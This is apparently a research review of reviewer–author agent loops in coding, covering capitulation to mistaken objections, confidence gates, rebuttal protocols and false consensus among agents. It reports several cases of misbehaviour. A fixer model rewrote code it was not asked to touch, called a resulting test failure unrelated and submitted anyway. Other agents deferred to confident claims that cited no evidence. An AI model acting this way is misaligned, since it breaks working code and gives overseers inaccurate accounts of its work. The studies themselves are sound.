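The full record had a small measured advantage over the strongest prompt. When the criticism contained hints, balanced accuracy across the four Flash models was 63.0–79.0% with the record and 61.3–79.0% with the strongest prompt. The record was ahead by at most 2.4 points and tied on 3.8 Flash. Without hints, the strongest prompt did better on two of the four models. In the hidden-test review of patches, authors with the strongest prompt made no edit after 27 of 114 valid reports (24%), compared with 42 of 95 (44%) for authors with the full record. But authors with the strongest prompt capitulated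 more often on two of the four models, including 3.8 Flash, where they did so 33.3% of the time.

Research on other models also finds that resistance to pressure tends to reduce openness to correction. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models. System prompts that warned only against deferring to the user also made the models less willing to accept an answer from a source described as reliable, such as a textbook. The two effects were closely correlated (0.87).

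Training can cause the same problem. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep correct answers when a user disagreed. On a fact-checking task, the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers fell by 32.9 percentage points. But its rate of correcting wrong answers also fell by about 50 points when it was shown real evidence. Training on both goals together reduced the conflict but didn't remove it.

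In *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026), a stand-firm prompt telling the small model Qwen3-4B not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect. The length of the reply mattered much more. When a user doubted its answer, Qwen corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers in replies of at most 96 tokens and 43.2% in replies of up to 1,024, while the share of right answers it abandoned rose only from 8.4% to 13.6%. Bui ran the patch experiments described above at low reasoning effort, so the default agents might have made better use of valid complaints with more reasoning.

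### Wrong or unfinished first attempts

An early record protects whatever the author believed at the time, even if it was wrong. This did the clearest harm in an experiment where five models each answered 50 financial questions and then received replies. The four Flash models often started with a wrong calculation, and more than 70% of the replies contained a helpful hint. With an early record, the Flash models' pass rates fell from 66% to 20%, 74% to 50%, 74% to 52% and 74% to 42%. Gemini 4.0 Argon, the strongest of the five, fell only from 86% to 84%. When four of the models wrote the record after the reply, no pass rate changed by more than eight points. Writing the record late was therefore an advantage here, although it hurt in the report trials.

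Recording what was checked can also hurt work on unfinished code. In one experiment, a simulated user made mistaken complaints during coding sessions. Keeping a record reduced needless edits for four of the five models, for example from 80% to 50% of complaints with 3.8 Flash. Task completion rose from 55% to 70% for 3.8 Flash (n = 20) and from 30% to 35% for Argon (n = 40), but fell for the other three models, from 45% to 20%, 20% to 15% and 45% to 25%. Bui's explanation is that a model may write its record before any tests have run and then hold on to an incomplete draft.

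The record can also keep an author open to correction in the middle of a task. In 17 sessions with 3.5 Flash, most of the complaints were valid bug reports about unfinished work. Authors with the rule alone made no edit after 6 of 11 valid reports, while authors with the full record edited after all 11. But the default agent also edited after every valid report, and it finished as many tasks as the agent with the record.

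### Recording only when unsure

Bui tried two schedules to limit both the lock-in and token use. Under Always-On Betting, the author updates the full record before every reply. Under On-Demand Betting, the author first gives a single confidence figure for its current work. If the figure is at least 0.9, the author skips the record and handles the reply as usual.

Bui compared them in coding sessions with equal shares of mistaken complaints and valid bug reports, with 20 tasks for each of the four Flash models:

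| Schedule | Tasks passed | Capitulations | Valid reports fixed | Extra tokens per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, no record | 35 of 80 | 12 of 94 | 25 of 45 | 0 |
| Record after each reply | 27 of 80 | 10 of 87 | 23 of 49 | 19,711 |
| Always-On | 22 of 80 | 11 of 91 | 18 of 46 | 17,527 |
| On-Demand | 29 of 80 | 9 of 81 | 18 of 39 | 2,702 |

On-Demand, in which agents record only when unsure, used 85% fewer tokens on records than Always-On, and more tasks passed. But the default agents still passed the most tasks and fixed the largest share of valid reports. On-Demand did best with 3.8 Flash, which fixed 17 of 23 valid reports instead of 12 in a two-run comparison. With that model, its task pass rate was still slightly below the default, at 52.5% against 57.5%, and the token reduction was smaller, at 67%.

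Skipping the record when the author is confident suits sessions in which the user comments on partly finished code. The record best protects finished and tested work, so the Always-On schedule fits better when an author submits a complete patch for review. Authors also have fewer occasions to write a record in that case.

### How far the results carry over to reviewer agents

Bui's simulated users made vague complaints, which put only mild pressure on the author agent. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the effect of a user's disagreement from that of the wrong answer the user proposed, and found that, for short factual answers, the proposed answer accounted for almost all of the persuasive effect. A reviewer agent that names a line and proposes a repair gives the author agent something much more concrete to adopt. Under Bui's rule, the author agent should check the claim, so the outcome depends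 on how well it can do so.

Bui tested only Gemini models, and the strongest, Argon, often had little to gain from the record. Argon broke none of the 15 correct reports by default and one with the record. In a separate review of exam answers, the record lowered its final accuracy from 68.1% to 63.8%. The record did help in patch review, where Argon's reversals fell from 9.9% to zero. A team with a strong author agent should therefore measure how often it gives in before adding a record.

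Over several rounds, a mistaken complaint can end up in the record as evidence. In one session, an agent had met all six goals and kept its work after a vague complaint. Its next checklist stated that the work needed revision and gave the complaint as evidence. After another complaint, the agent rewrote the module, and the new version met only one of the six goals. One safeguard would be to accept only test results, files and the original requirements as evidence, and to list unresolved complaints separately.

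### Adding the record to a reviewer loop

Always-On Betting adds one model call per turn. A reviewer loop could skip that call when the reviewer approves the work, because no record is needed. If the reviewer objects, the program can hold back the objection until the author has written its record, which preserves the timing that mattered in the report trials.

The program should request the record in a separate call instead of relying on the author agent to remember to write it. On some long tasks without user feedback, Bui left it to the agents to write a checklist. Two of the four models never wrote one, and a third did in only 13.5% of runs.

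An author that starts in a fresh session, like Imbue's fixer, has no checks of its own to record. It would need to run the tests before it sees the review, or receive the original author's record along with the code. Otherwise its probabilities would be guesses about work it didn't do, and a guess of 0.5 or more would let it keep the code unchanged after a vague objection.

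## Revising only when confidence is low

A confidence gate usually lets an author agent change its work only if its confidence in that work is below a threshold. A gate can also use the agent's confidence in the objection or in its planned edit.

### Three kinds of confidence

- Confidence in the original is the probability that the work meets the disputed requirement, as the author judges it before reading the objection.
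- Confidence in the objection is the probability that the reviewer is right, given its reasons and its past record.
- Confidence in the revision is a judgment about whether the planned edit will leave the work better or worse.

The author can estimate the effect of a revision as follows:

expected improvement = P(objection right) × P(edit fixes the defect) − P(objection wrong) × P(edit breaks correct work)

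In the two invented disputes below, the author starts out 80% sure of its work.

| | Large rewrite | One-line fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original is right | 80%, so keep it | 80%, so keep it |
| Objection is right | 60%, so revise | 30%, so keep the original |
| Edit would fix a real defect | 30% | 90% |
| Edit would break correct work | 50% | 2% |
| Expected improvement | 0.18 − 0.20 = −0.02, so keep the original | 0.27 − 0.014 = +0.256, so revise |

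In the first dispute the reviewer is probably right, but the rewrite is slightly more likely to do harm than good. The one-line fix in the second dispute is safe enough to be worth making even though the reviewer is probably wrong. If one error is worse than the other, the author can weight them as in the loss formula. The one-line fix is still worth making unless broken work is more than 19 times as bad as a missed defect.

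In *Return or Revise?*, Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026) compared confidence in the original with confidence in the revision, using factual questions instead of code. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25,870 questions from memory. A search system then found five Wikipedia passages for each question, and the model could revise its answer. Two copies of the model, given extra training, served as gates. One predicted whether the first answer was right, and the other predicted whether the revision would repair or break it.

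Always revising raised accuracy from 47.4% to between 53.7% and 57.8%, depending on the search method. The gate that judged the first answer added another 0.6–1.1 percentage points, and the gate that judged the revision added 1.1–1.3. The difference between the gates was statistically significant for only one of the three search methods. Even the better gate let through 38–46% of the harmful revisions. In one harmful revision, the model switched from Anne Boleyn to Anne of Cleves, although a passage naming both women confirmed that Boleyn was Henry VIII's second wife.

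Asking the model how confident it was hardly helped. A gate based on these confidence ratings revised 85–93% of the answers and gained less than 0.1 points over always revising. Most of the trained gate's advantage came from the passages, and its gain fell to about 0.2 points without them as input. The objection plays a similar role in a reviewer loop, so a gate there should probably use the objection's content.

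### Gates on self-revision

In *Confidence Matters*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early case for revising only when confidence is low. They sorted 100 school maths questions by whether GPT-3.5 answered them consistently. When they told the model that its answer had problems, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 77.4% on the 87 consistent questions but rose from 27.7% to 39.2% on the other 13. They then told the model to keep its answer if it was very confident and to update it otherwise. On a larger set of maths questions, this prompt raised accuracy from 74.9% to 77.1% for one version of GPT-3.5 and from 92.5% to 93.4% for GPT-4.

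Newer models didn't show the same gain. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) ran the published prompts on two sizes of Qwen3.5. The 4B model went from 81.8% to 81.5%, and the 9B model fell from 89.5% to 85.5%. OpenAI has retired the GPT-3.5 version that Li and colleagues used, so nobody can rerun the original test.

#### Comparing a gate with no gate

Zhang tested gates more broadly, using 82 combinations of 29 open-weight models and tasks in reading comprehension, school maths and causal inference. Each model answered a question and then reconsidered it without any new information. The gate was a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict when revision would help. It used signals from the first answer, such as the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words and whether the answer was in the expected format.

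A gate is worth having only if it beats both never revising and always revising, because neither of those needs a gate. In a reviewer loop, they correspond to an author that ignores the reviewer and an author that obeys every objection. Four of Zhang's results show why both comparisons matter:

| Model and task | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
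| Qwen2.5-7B, reading comprehension | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, school maths | 21.7% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, causal inference | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

Llama scored 26 points higher with gated revision than with its first answers, but nearly all of that gain came from revision itself. Judging from Zhang's counts, the gate blocked about 20 harmful changes and 12 helpful ones, a net benefit of 8 answers in 1,319. Qwen3-Coder's gate blocked the entire 27.6-point gain that revision would have brought.

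Zhang reports results for the gate in 78 of the 82 combinations, and the gate beat both simple policies in 29 of those, often by less than a point. Nineteen of the 29 wins were in reading comprehension, where always revising hurt 20 of 28 models, so the gate had plenty of harm to prevent. Some of the wins may be overstated, because Zhang couldn't confirm that every gate was tested on examples that weren't used to tune it.

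The wording of the request to reconsider also mattered. Zhang tested five instructions with 11 models on reading comprehension, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least. Stronger encouragement to switch answers added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

#### Format repair

Some apparent corrections change only the form of an answer. A model may work out the right answer but run out of tokens before stating it in the required form, so the scoring program marks it wrong. If the model states the same answer properly on its second attempt, the score rises as though it had corrected a mistake. Chen and colleagues call this format repair.

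The researchers separated format repair from real changes in 29 combinations of model and task, using models with 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. The largest gain was 14.5 points, by Qwen3.5-9B on multiple-choice exam questions. Only 0.7 points of that gain came from cases in which the program could read the answers from both before and after revision. The researchers then forced the model to finish its existing reasoning from before and after revision with a readable answer. The gain shrank to 5.3 points, so format repair explained most of it but perhaps not all.

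Format repair added nothing in the four coding combinations, probably because the tests run the code directly. Format repair is a bigger concern for reports and written answers. A coding trial could still have a similar problem if an author's first patch doesn't apply but its second does, so experimenters should count those cases separately.

Chen and colleagues also worked out when a gate can pay off:

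gain over never revising = (share wrong at first × share of those revised × repair rate) − (share right at first × share of those revised × damage rate)

In one of their invented cases, 74% of answers are right at first, and revising fixes 28% of wrong answers but breaks 96% of right ones. Accuracy improves only if the gate selects wrong answers for revision at nearly ten times the rate it selects right ones. Even a signal that ranks a wrong answer below a right one 80% of the time would raise accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

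Among real models, the 0.8B and 2B models often changed their answers, but their confidence poorly predicted which changes would help. The larger models rarely changed a readable answer, so even a perfect gate would have gained little. Only one of the 25 combinations tested for gating looked marginally promising, and its gate gained just 0.5 points on held-out test questions.

The models in Zhang and in Chen and colleagues worked only from their own first answers, without an outside reviewer, which limits how much revision could help. A reviewer agent can make revision more valuable by pointing out a defect the author missed, or it can argue persuasively for a mistake. Results from self-revision therefore don't show how well a gate would handle a reviewer's objections.

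### Permission to skip an issue

Imbue's trial, reported in April 2026, did include a reviewer. The company ran its implementer, reviewer and fixer on Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro. For one experiment it chose 15 patches that already passed every test. The reviewer found issues in eight of them. Six of the issues were requests for more tests, and two concerned possible logic or runtime errors. After the fixer had dealt with the comments, one patch failed tests it had previously passed. One failure in eight patches gives a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to 53%, so the true rate is very uncertain.

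Imbue describes one such failure. Claude Opus had correctly fixed how a browser reads colour values, and the reviewer asked for tests of percentages and boundary values. Claude Sonnet, the weaker model acting as fixer, added the tests but also rewrote the rounding code without being asked. An existing test then failed, but Sonnet dismissed the failure as unrelated and submitted the change. The reviewer's request was reasonable, so a gate that checked only whether the objection was right would have let this revision through.

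Longer review comments made the weaker fixer change more code. Imbue compared full comments of more than 6,000 characters with summaries of under 1,000, in 64 trials covering 16 tasks:

| Fixer | Lines changed with full comments, average (maximum) | Lines changed with summaries, average (maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 11 (58) | 9 (52) |
| Claude Sonnet | 46 (343) | 19 (160) |

In one task, the original patch passed 16 of 17 tests. When Sonnet got a summary of three quality issues, it fixed them all in four lines, and the patch still passed 16 tests. When it got the full comments, it changed 113 lines across eight files, and the patch passed only 8 tests. This is a reason to ask reviewers for a short reproduction instead of a long explanation.

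Imbue then softened the instruction to fix the issues. One version told the fixer to address them "when you are confident the fix is correct". Another told it to skip any issue it wasn't confident it could fix safely. All the softer versions reduced Sonnet's excess changes and eliminated its catastrophic regressions. The exact wording made little difference. Opus was largely unaffected.

These prompts allow a revision only when the author is confident in it, so they can prevent damage even when the author doesn't recognise a mistaken objection. In the cache example, the author might believe the complaint about the missing test and add a duplicate, which is harmless. But it wouldn't rewrite the existing test unless it was sure the new version would still detect the leak. It could also fix the deletion bug, since adding the tenant to the key is a small and fairly safe change.

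Permission to skip is the contest protocol with the least overhead. It takes one sentence in the prompt and no extra model calls or review rounds. But if the author agent skips an issue silently, the reviewer can't respond and nobody finds out that a defect may remain. Imbue recommends that people focus on the skipped issues, so the prompt should also require the agent to list each one with a reason.

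The evidence for this protocol is still thin. Imbue doesn't report how many valid issues its fixers skipped. Across all its tasks, review and fixing didn't produce a statistically significant change in the average score. Some objections were clearly worth acting on, though. One patch to a firewall module passed 22 of 23 tests before review and all 23 afterward, with either fixer and either length of comment, so an author that skipped that issue would have left a real bug in place.

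### How gates go wrong

#### Overconfident authors

Revising only when confidence is low helps little if the author agent is sure of nearly everything. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A fresh copy of each model, which could read the code but not run tests, then estimated the probability that the patch was correct.

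| Model | Patches that were correct | Average estimate | Chance that a correct patch got a higher estimate than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |

Guessing would give 50% in the last column. The inspecting models rated 72% of the failing patches at 0.7 or higher, so a rule that revised only patches rated below 0.7 would have left most of the failing ones unchanged.

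A team can raise the threshold to allow for general overconfidence, but this won't help if correct and wrong patches get the same ratings. Asking the inspecting models to look for bugs before giving an estimate lowered confidence in all three. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for correct and wrong patches, so a gate would work no better. Claude's and Gemini's fell further for wrong patches, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. The bug search also raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per patch. These models are about a year old, and an author that has run its own tests should be able to judge its work better.

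#### One figure for the whole patch

A single confidence figure can't separate a strong part of a patch from a weak one. In the cache example, the author recorded 0.95 confidence in the claim about separate entries and their test, and 0.7 in the claim about deletion. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is about 0.67. A gate that permits changes only when confidence is below 0.75 would open the whole patch to revision, including the good test, while lowering the threshold to 0.5 would protect the whole patch, including the deletion bug. If confidence were recorded for each claim in advance, the 0.75 threshold would protect the test and still allow the deletion fix.

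In *PEAR* (2026), a method for debates between several agents, each agent gives one confidence figure for its whole answer but accepts or rejects each critique separately. An author agent could likewise accept or reject each reviewer objection separately, so that one doubtful comment doesn't determine how it handles the others.

#### Valid objections skipped

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, examined how models answering multiple-choice questions reacted to suggestions from a simulated user:

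| Model | Right answers abandoned after a wrong suggestion | Wrong answers corrected after a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.9% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% |

GPT-4o-mini looks safest when tested only on mistaken suggestions, but it ignored more than two-thirds of the valid ones. It has the lowest balanced accuracy, at 64%, compared with 76% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 86% for GPT-4o. The models are old and the suggestions came without reasons, but a softened fixer prompt could hide the same tendency to ignore valid suggestions.

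A team can measure how often an author agent skips valid objections by planting known defects in some patches and giving the author valid objections to them. Low confidence in a repair is a good reason not to attempt it, but it isn't evidence that the objection is wrong. If the harness has confirmed a reproduction of the issue and the task supports the expected result, an author that declines to fix the issue should have to report it as unresolved.

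## Rebuttal rounds between author and reviewer

In a rebuttal round, an author agent that declines an objection sends its reasons to the reviewer agent before changing the disputed code. The reasons may be wrong, so the reviewer checks them and either withdraws the objection or stands by it. The author can correct a reviewer that misread the code, but it can also persuade the reviewer to withdraw an objection about a real bug.

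### A complete exchange

Witchel's UT Austin slides describe a format for rebuttal rounds. A script records the author's change, including uncommitted files, and a second model acts as reviewer with read-only access to the repository. The reviewer numbers its objections and gives each one a location, a claim, a required action and two labels.

The class label identifies the kind of problem. *Premise* means the requested goal or an assumption behind it is wrong, *quality* means a concrete defect in the work, and *tooling* means a problem outside the author's working files. The severity label determines what kind of reply the author must give. A *blocker* prevents acceptance until the two agents resolve it, an *improve* objection calls for a change, an investigation or evidence, and a *nit* needs only an acknowledgment.

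The author then puts every objection number under exactly one of four headings: Addressing, Pushing back, Investigating or Acknowledged. A missing, repeated or invented number makes the reply invalid, so a simple script can catch an author that ignores an objection.

Here is the format applied to the cache fix. Objections 1 and 3 follow the slides, and objection 2 is the invented deletion bug.

| No. | Objection | Class and severity | Author's reply |
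|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No test covers two tenants that share a user number | Quality, improve | **Pushing back:** the isolation test creates user 7 under tenants A and B, and it fails on the old key |
| 2 | Deletion still uses the user number alone | Quality, blocker | **Addressing:** add the tenant to the key used for deletion, with a test |
| 3 | The documentation doesn't explain the key format | Quality, nit | **Acknowledged:** clarify the documentation |

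In the next round, the reviewer reads the test that the author cited and sees that it creates both users and compares their entries. A reviewer with read-only access may be unable to run the test to confirm that it fails on the old key, so the harness should run it and attach the result. The reviewer then withdraws objection 1 and inspects the deletion fix as new code.

Suppose the author had instead contested objection 2 by citing its passing tests. The reviewer would find that none of those tests deletes a record, and the objection would stand. If a blocker is still open at the last permitted round, a person receives the exact disagreement. An objection to the premise goes to a person straight away, because two agents can't settle what the project's goals should be.

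Checking the numbers shows only that the author replied to every objection. The author could still push back on each one with a poor reason, or leave an objection marked Investigating indefinitely. Witchel's slides include no trial of the format, so its effect on wrongful capitulation and wrongful refusal is unknown.

### A critic that contests the review

In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill also have agents argue before anyone edits, but the author takes no part. A third agent, the critic, contests the review on the author's behalf. (The Meta-Reviewer prompt printed in the same paper belongs to MARS, a design with three separate reviewers that Qiu and Gill used for comparison.) The procedure has two loops, one inside the other:

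1. The author writes a version of the code, or of a plan, and logs what changed.
2. The reviewer inspects that version and writes a review. Nobody may edit the work until the reviewer and critic have finished.
3. A fresh critic, with the same material as the reviewer, checks whether each reported bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any. It then agrees or disagrees with the review.
4. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer answers with a revised review, and the critic looks again. They have up to five rounds.
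5. If the reviewer found no flaws on its first pass and the critic agreed at once, the loop ends and the work stands. Otherwise the author edits it, and a new review begins.

Freezing the work stops the author from changing code in response to an objection that the critic is about to refute. Once the review is final, though, the author has no protection from mistaken objections. On short programming tasks, the author's prompt tells it to rewrite the complete code to address the review and output only code, so it can't dispute an objection. The instructions for larger tasks require the author, reviewer and critic to agree, but include no step for the author to object.

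The acceptance rule can also send correct code back for editing. If the reviewer raises a false alarm and the critic persuades it to drop the objection, the final review is clean, but the work still goes back to the author because the two needed a discussion. Qiu and Gill reason that work isn't ready if the reviewer had to think twice. When the patch is correct, though, the extra pass could prompt the author to make a needless edit.

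#### Results on code

Qiu and Gill used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model now more than a year old, for every agent. They tested six methods on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and three of those methods on SWE-bench Verified.

| Method | LiveCodeBench, all 105 tasks | LiveCodeBench, 57 hard tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | 35 solved | 71.6% |
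| Self-review | 77% | 35 solved | – |
| One reviewer | 77% | 36 solved | – |
| Two reviewers | 75% | 34 solved | – |
| MARS | 82% | 39 solved | 72.6% |
| Adversarial Review | 87% | 43 solved | 75.2% |

On LiveCodeBench, Adversarial Review solved about ten more tasks than a single-reviewer setup did. Some of this gain may come from the extra rounds of revision rather than from the critic. With a single reviewer, the author agent edited its code once, whereas Adversarial Review allows several edits, each followed by a new review. A fairer comparison would allow the single reviewer as many rounds.

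On SWE-bench Verified, the method solved 18 more tasks than an agent with no review. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −2 to +9 percentage points, though comparing the results task by task would narrow it. Qiu and Gill did not test a single-reviewer group on this benchmark, and Adversarial Review also had the agent write a plan and defend it to the reviewers before editing the code. The gain could therefore come from the plan, the reviewer or the critic.

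The median number of tokens used per task was about 4.5 times as high with the method as without review. If total token use rose by the same factor, each additional solved task took about as many tokens as 97 attempts without review. Neither benchmark result measures how often the loop broke code that was already correct.

#### One patch that the critic saved and one that it didn't

In one SWE-bench task, clearing the axes in the plotting library Matplotlib also erased the user's choice of which axis labels to hide. The unreviewed agent and MARS wrote patches of 45 and 50 lines that left the faulty reset in place and restored the settings afterwards. Both patches failed the hidden tests. The reviewer in Adversarial Review started with the same mistaken approach, but the critic caught the mistake and the reviewer agreed at once. The author then removed the faulty reset with a patch of about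 20 lines, which passed the tests.

A task in the astronomy library Astropy had the opposite result. The issue asked for a new option when writing tables in a text format. Without review, the agent added it in 24 lines and passed the hidden tests. Under Adversarial Review, the reviewer asked during planning what would happen if a user called the reading function separately, and the critic didn't reject the question as out of scope. The author added a new reading function and removed a stable setting, and the 32-line patch failed. Qiu and Gill blame the reviewer's speculative question for the failure and suggest making the critic check scope explicitly.

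An author allowed to reply could have answered that the issue was only about the writing. But an author inclined to please might have accepted the suggestion anyway, and the protocol didn't require the reviewer to show that anything was broken.

### False consensus

Qiu and Gill also tested the reviews alone, without any edits by an author, on 100 real pull requests from the SWE-PRBench benchmark. GPT-5.2 compared each method's comments with those of the human reviewers and computed an F1 score, which combines the share of the method's comments that match a human comment with the share of human comments that the method found. Adversarial Review scored 0.457, below one reviewer (0.495), MARS (0.501) and two reviewers (0.503).

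In one of the poor reviews, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three hedged concerns. The critic, which was meant to filter out weak objections, accepted them all and added a speculative one of its own. A formatting step turned each objection into a separate comment, and GPT-5.2 marked three of the five as fabricated.

In another case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic raised a concern about a bug, which Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer answered with a confident general argument that cited no code. The critic gave in, and the final review omitted the bug. MARS, whose reviewers never talk to one another, caught it.

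Qiu and Gill call it false consensus when agents agree without enough evidence. A person reading the result might think two agents had confirmed it independently when one had only deferred to the other.

Larger groups can make the same mistake. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a month-long search in which language-model agents looked for security flaws. All ten agents assigned to check one finding agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a serious flaw. A fresh agent then compiled the library, ran three test cases and showed that the flaw didn't exist.

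Agents in the same campaign also unanimously dismissed a real flaw in the colour-management library lcms2. The smallest input known to trigger it was 174 MB, which seemed too large for an attacker to deliver. Another agent, assigned to search the possible input dimensions, found a 4.8 KB trigger, and the flaw is now registered as CVE-2026-41254. Like a good author rebuttal, the argument for dismissal cited a specific figure and drew a sensible conclusion, but it relied on an incomplete search. Agarwal worked alone and revised the procedure along the way, so these cases show that such errors can happen but not how often they do.

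#### Making disagreement specific

Qiu and Gill responded to the poor review scores by changing only the prompts. The critic now had to choose one of three verdicts, and each one bound the reviewer to a particular response:

| Critic's verdict | What the critic supplies | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Nothing further | Keep every objection as written |
| Disagree, with evidence | Code that contradicts an objection | Revise or drop the objection |
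| Disagree, with a concern | A doubt that it can't support with code | Cite code that confirms the bug, or cite code that refutes it and drop the objection |

The F1 score rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest score of any method tested. Under these rules, neither side can settle a doubt about an objection just by sounding confident.

Under a further instruction, the reviewer must include any missed bug the critic adds, whatever the critic's verdict. This would have kept the real bug in the review where the critic gave in. But the instruction sets no standard of evidence for the critic's additions, so a speculative one could be included just as easily.

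The improvement is also less certain than it looks, because Qiu and Gill used the same 100 pull requests to find the failures and to test the new prompts. The F1 score measures resemblance to human comments, so it can penalise a valid objection that no human raised. The SWE-bench run used the older two-verdict prompts, so it doesn't show whether typed disagreement leads to better patches.

### The case for letting authors argue

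An author can often clear up a misreading with one fact, as the developer in the study by Cynthia and colleagues did by pointing to the check four lines above. If an author agent in that position couldn't reply, it would have to add a second check or ignore the reviewer.

Human peer review offers some support for evidence-based replies. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) analysed two years of submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference where authors answer their reviewers before the decision. Precise clarifications backed by evidence correlated with higher scores, while vague or defensive replies had little effect. About 20% of the accepted papers probably benefited from score increases after a rebuttal. The correlation may not be causal, because authors with better papers may also have better evidence to offer.

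Language models also respond to the quality of an argument to some extent. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged each answer with the reasoning of another model that disagreed. When the original answer was wrong, the challenge was always correct. On average, the models switched to the challenger's answer in 66.4% of cases where they had been wrong and 45.2% where they had been right. If reviewers behaved the same way, they would drop mistaken objections more often than valid ones after a rebuttal.

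### The case against

A reviewer that drops 45% of its valid objections under challenge is still a poor safeguard, and a challenger may not even need an argument. Kim and Khashabi varied how the models met the opposing view:

| How the opposing answer appeared | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| As a follow-up, with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| As a follow-up, with no reasoning | 16.4% | 31.7% |
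| As a follow-up saying "The answer should be" the alternative | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| Side by side with the original, for the model to judge | 31.1% | 55.7% |

The blunt assertion was the most persuasive, although it included no reasons. The users were simulated and the models were older, and a reviewer agent might defer less to another agent than to a user.

Newer models acting as reviewers also raised their scores after rebuttals. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 review 100 ICLR papers, then answered their criticisms with confident rebuttals that contained no new evidence. On a ten-point scale, scores rose by an average of 0.42 points with Gemini and 0.65 with GPT. Scores increased for 81% of papers according to the text (89% according to a caption), and none fell. Wang and colleagues didn't establish which criticisms were valid, so some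 increases may have been fair corrections, although a rebuttal without new evidence gives a reviewer no good reason to change a score.

Rebuttals also tend to claim that the code is safe, which models check poorly. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this with security audits of C and C++ functions. Each audit included notes from an analysis program. Some were false assurances that a missing check was present, and others were false warnings that an existing check was missing. They compared both with true notes about the same operations.

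False assurances lowered the share of vulnerable functions that the model deepseek-chat caught from 75% to 64%. In a follow-up with seven other models, four lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False warnings didn't significantly lower accuracy for any of the eleven model configurations in the study, and they raised it for two. Models tend to look for a check when told it is missing and to move on when told it is present. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances. Not every model behaved like this, and the assurances and warnings came from a tool, not from an author defending its work. Still, a reviewer may likewise accept an author's assurance that "the tenant is already in the key" without checking.

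A rebuttal also makes the reviewer less independent, because it passes the author's own diagnosis to a reviewer that should start from the code. *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) bans authors from disputing audits of their own work for this reason, though Dong and Chen haven't measured the effect of this precaution.

### How selective the author has to be

Whether rebuttals help depends on which objections the author disputes and how the reviewer responds. Suppose 65 of 100 objections are valid, as in the earlier estimate for one Opus reviewer, and the reviewer concedes as often as Kim and Khashabi's models did under full reasoning. Suppose also that one in five edits made in response to a mistaken objection breaks correct work.

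| The author disputes | Mistaken objections withdrawn | Breakages avoided | Valid objections withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 23 | About 5 | 29 |
| 80% of mistaken objections and 10% of valid ones | 19 | About 4 | 3 |

An author agent that disputes every objection does far more harm than good. One that first checks each objection does about as much good as harm, not counting the edits it avoids or the work of the extra round. These estimates combine unrelated experiments with invented rates, so only the pattern matters. Disputes can do harm because withdrawing a valid objection leaves a defect in place, while withdrawing a mistaken one often only avoids a harmless edit. An author agent should therefore run a test or reread the relevant code before it disputes an objection.

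### Safeguards with measured effects

Liu and Gao tried several safeguards to make a model more careful with false assurances. The table shows how deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions changed. They developed the safeguards on two sets of functions and tested only two of the safeguards on functions they hadn't used for development.

| Safeguard | Change during development | Change on new functions |
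|---|---|---|
| Present each assurance as a claim to verify | +18 points | +7 points, not significant |
| Print the cited source line beside each note | No effect | – |
| Have the model give a verdict before it sees the notes | +5 points | – |
| Check each note in a separate call and hide refuted notes | +6 points | – |
| Check each note in a separate call and show which ones the code contradicts | +13 points | +12 points |

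The last safeguard is the best supported. On 300 new pairs of functions, it raised detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002) without hurting performance when the notes were true. With a second model, qwen-plus, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

The failed replication in the first row is a reason for caution about prompt changes such as Qiu and Gill's typed verdicts, which had no separate test set. The second row is a problem for any protocol that only asks for citations, because even when the printed line contradicted the note, the model didn't use the contradiction unless something made it check.

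A reviewer loop could copy the best-supported safeguard by splitting the author's rebuttal into factual claims and checking each one against the code in a fresh model call. The reviewer would then see which claims the code contradicts. If the author wrongly claimed that deletion already uses the tenant, the model would need to read only one function to refute it.

Asking a model to verify individual notes suits rebuttals better than objections. When Liu and Gao tried this with deepseek-chat, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and only 2% of the true ones. But it also refuted 45% of the true warnings, so using the same check to screen a reviewer's objections could throw out many valid ones.

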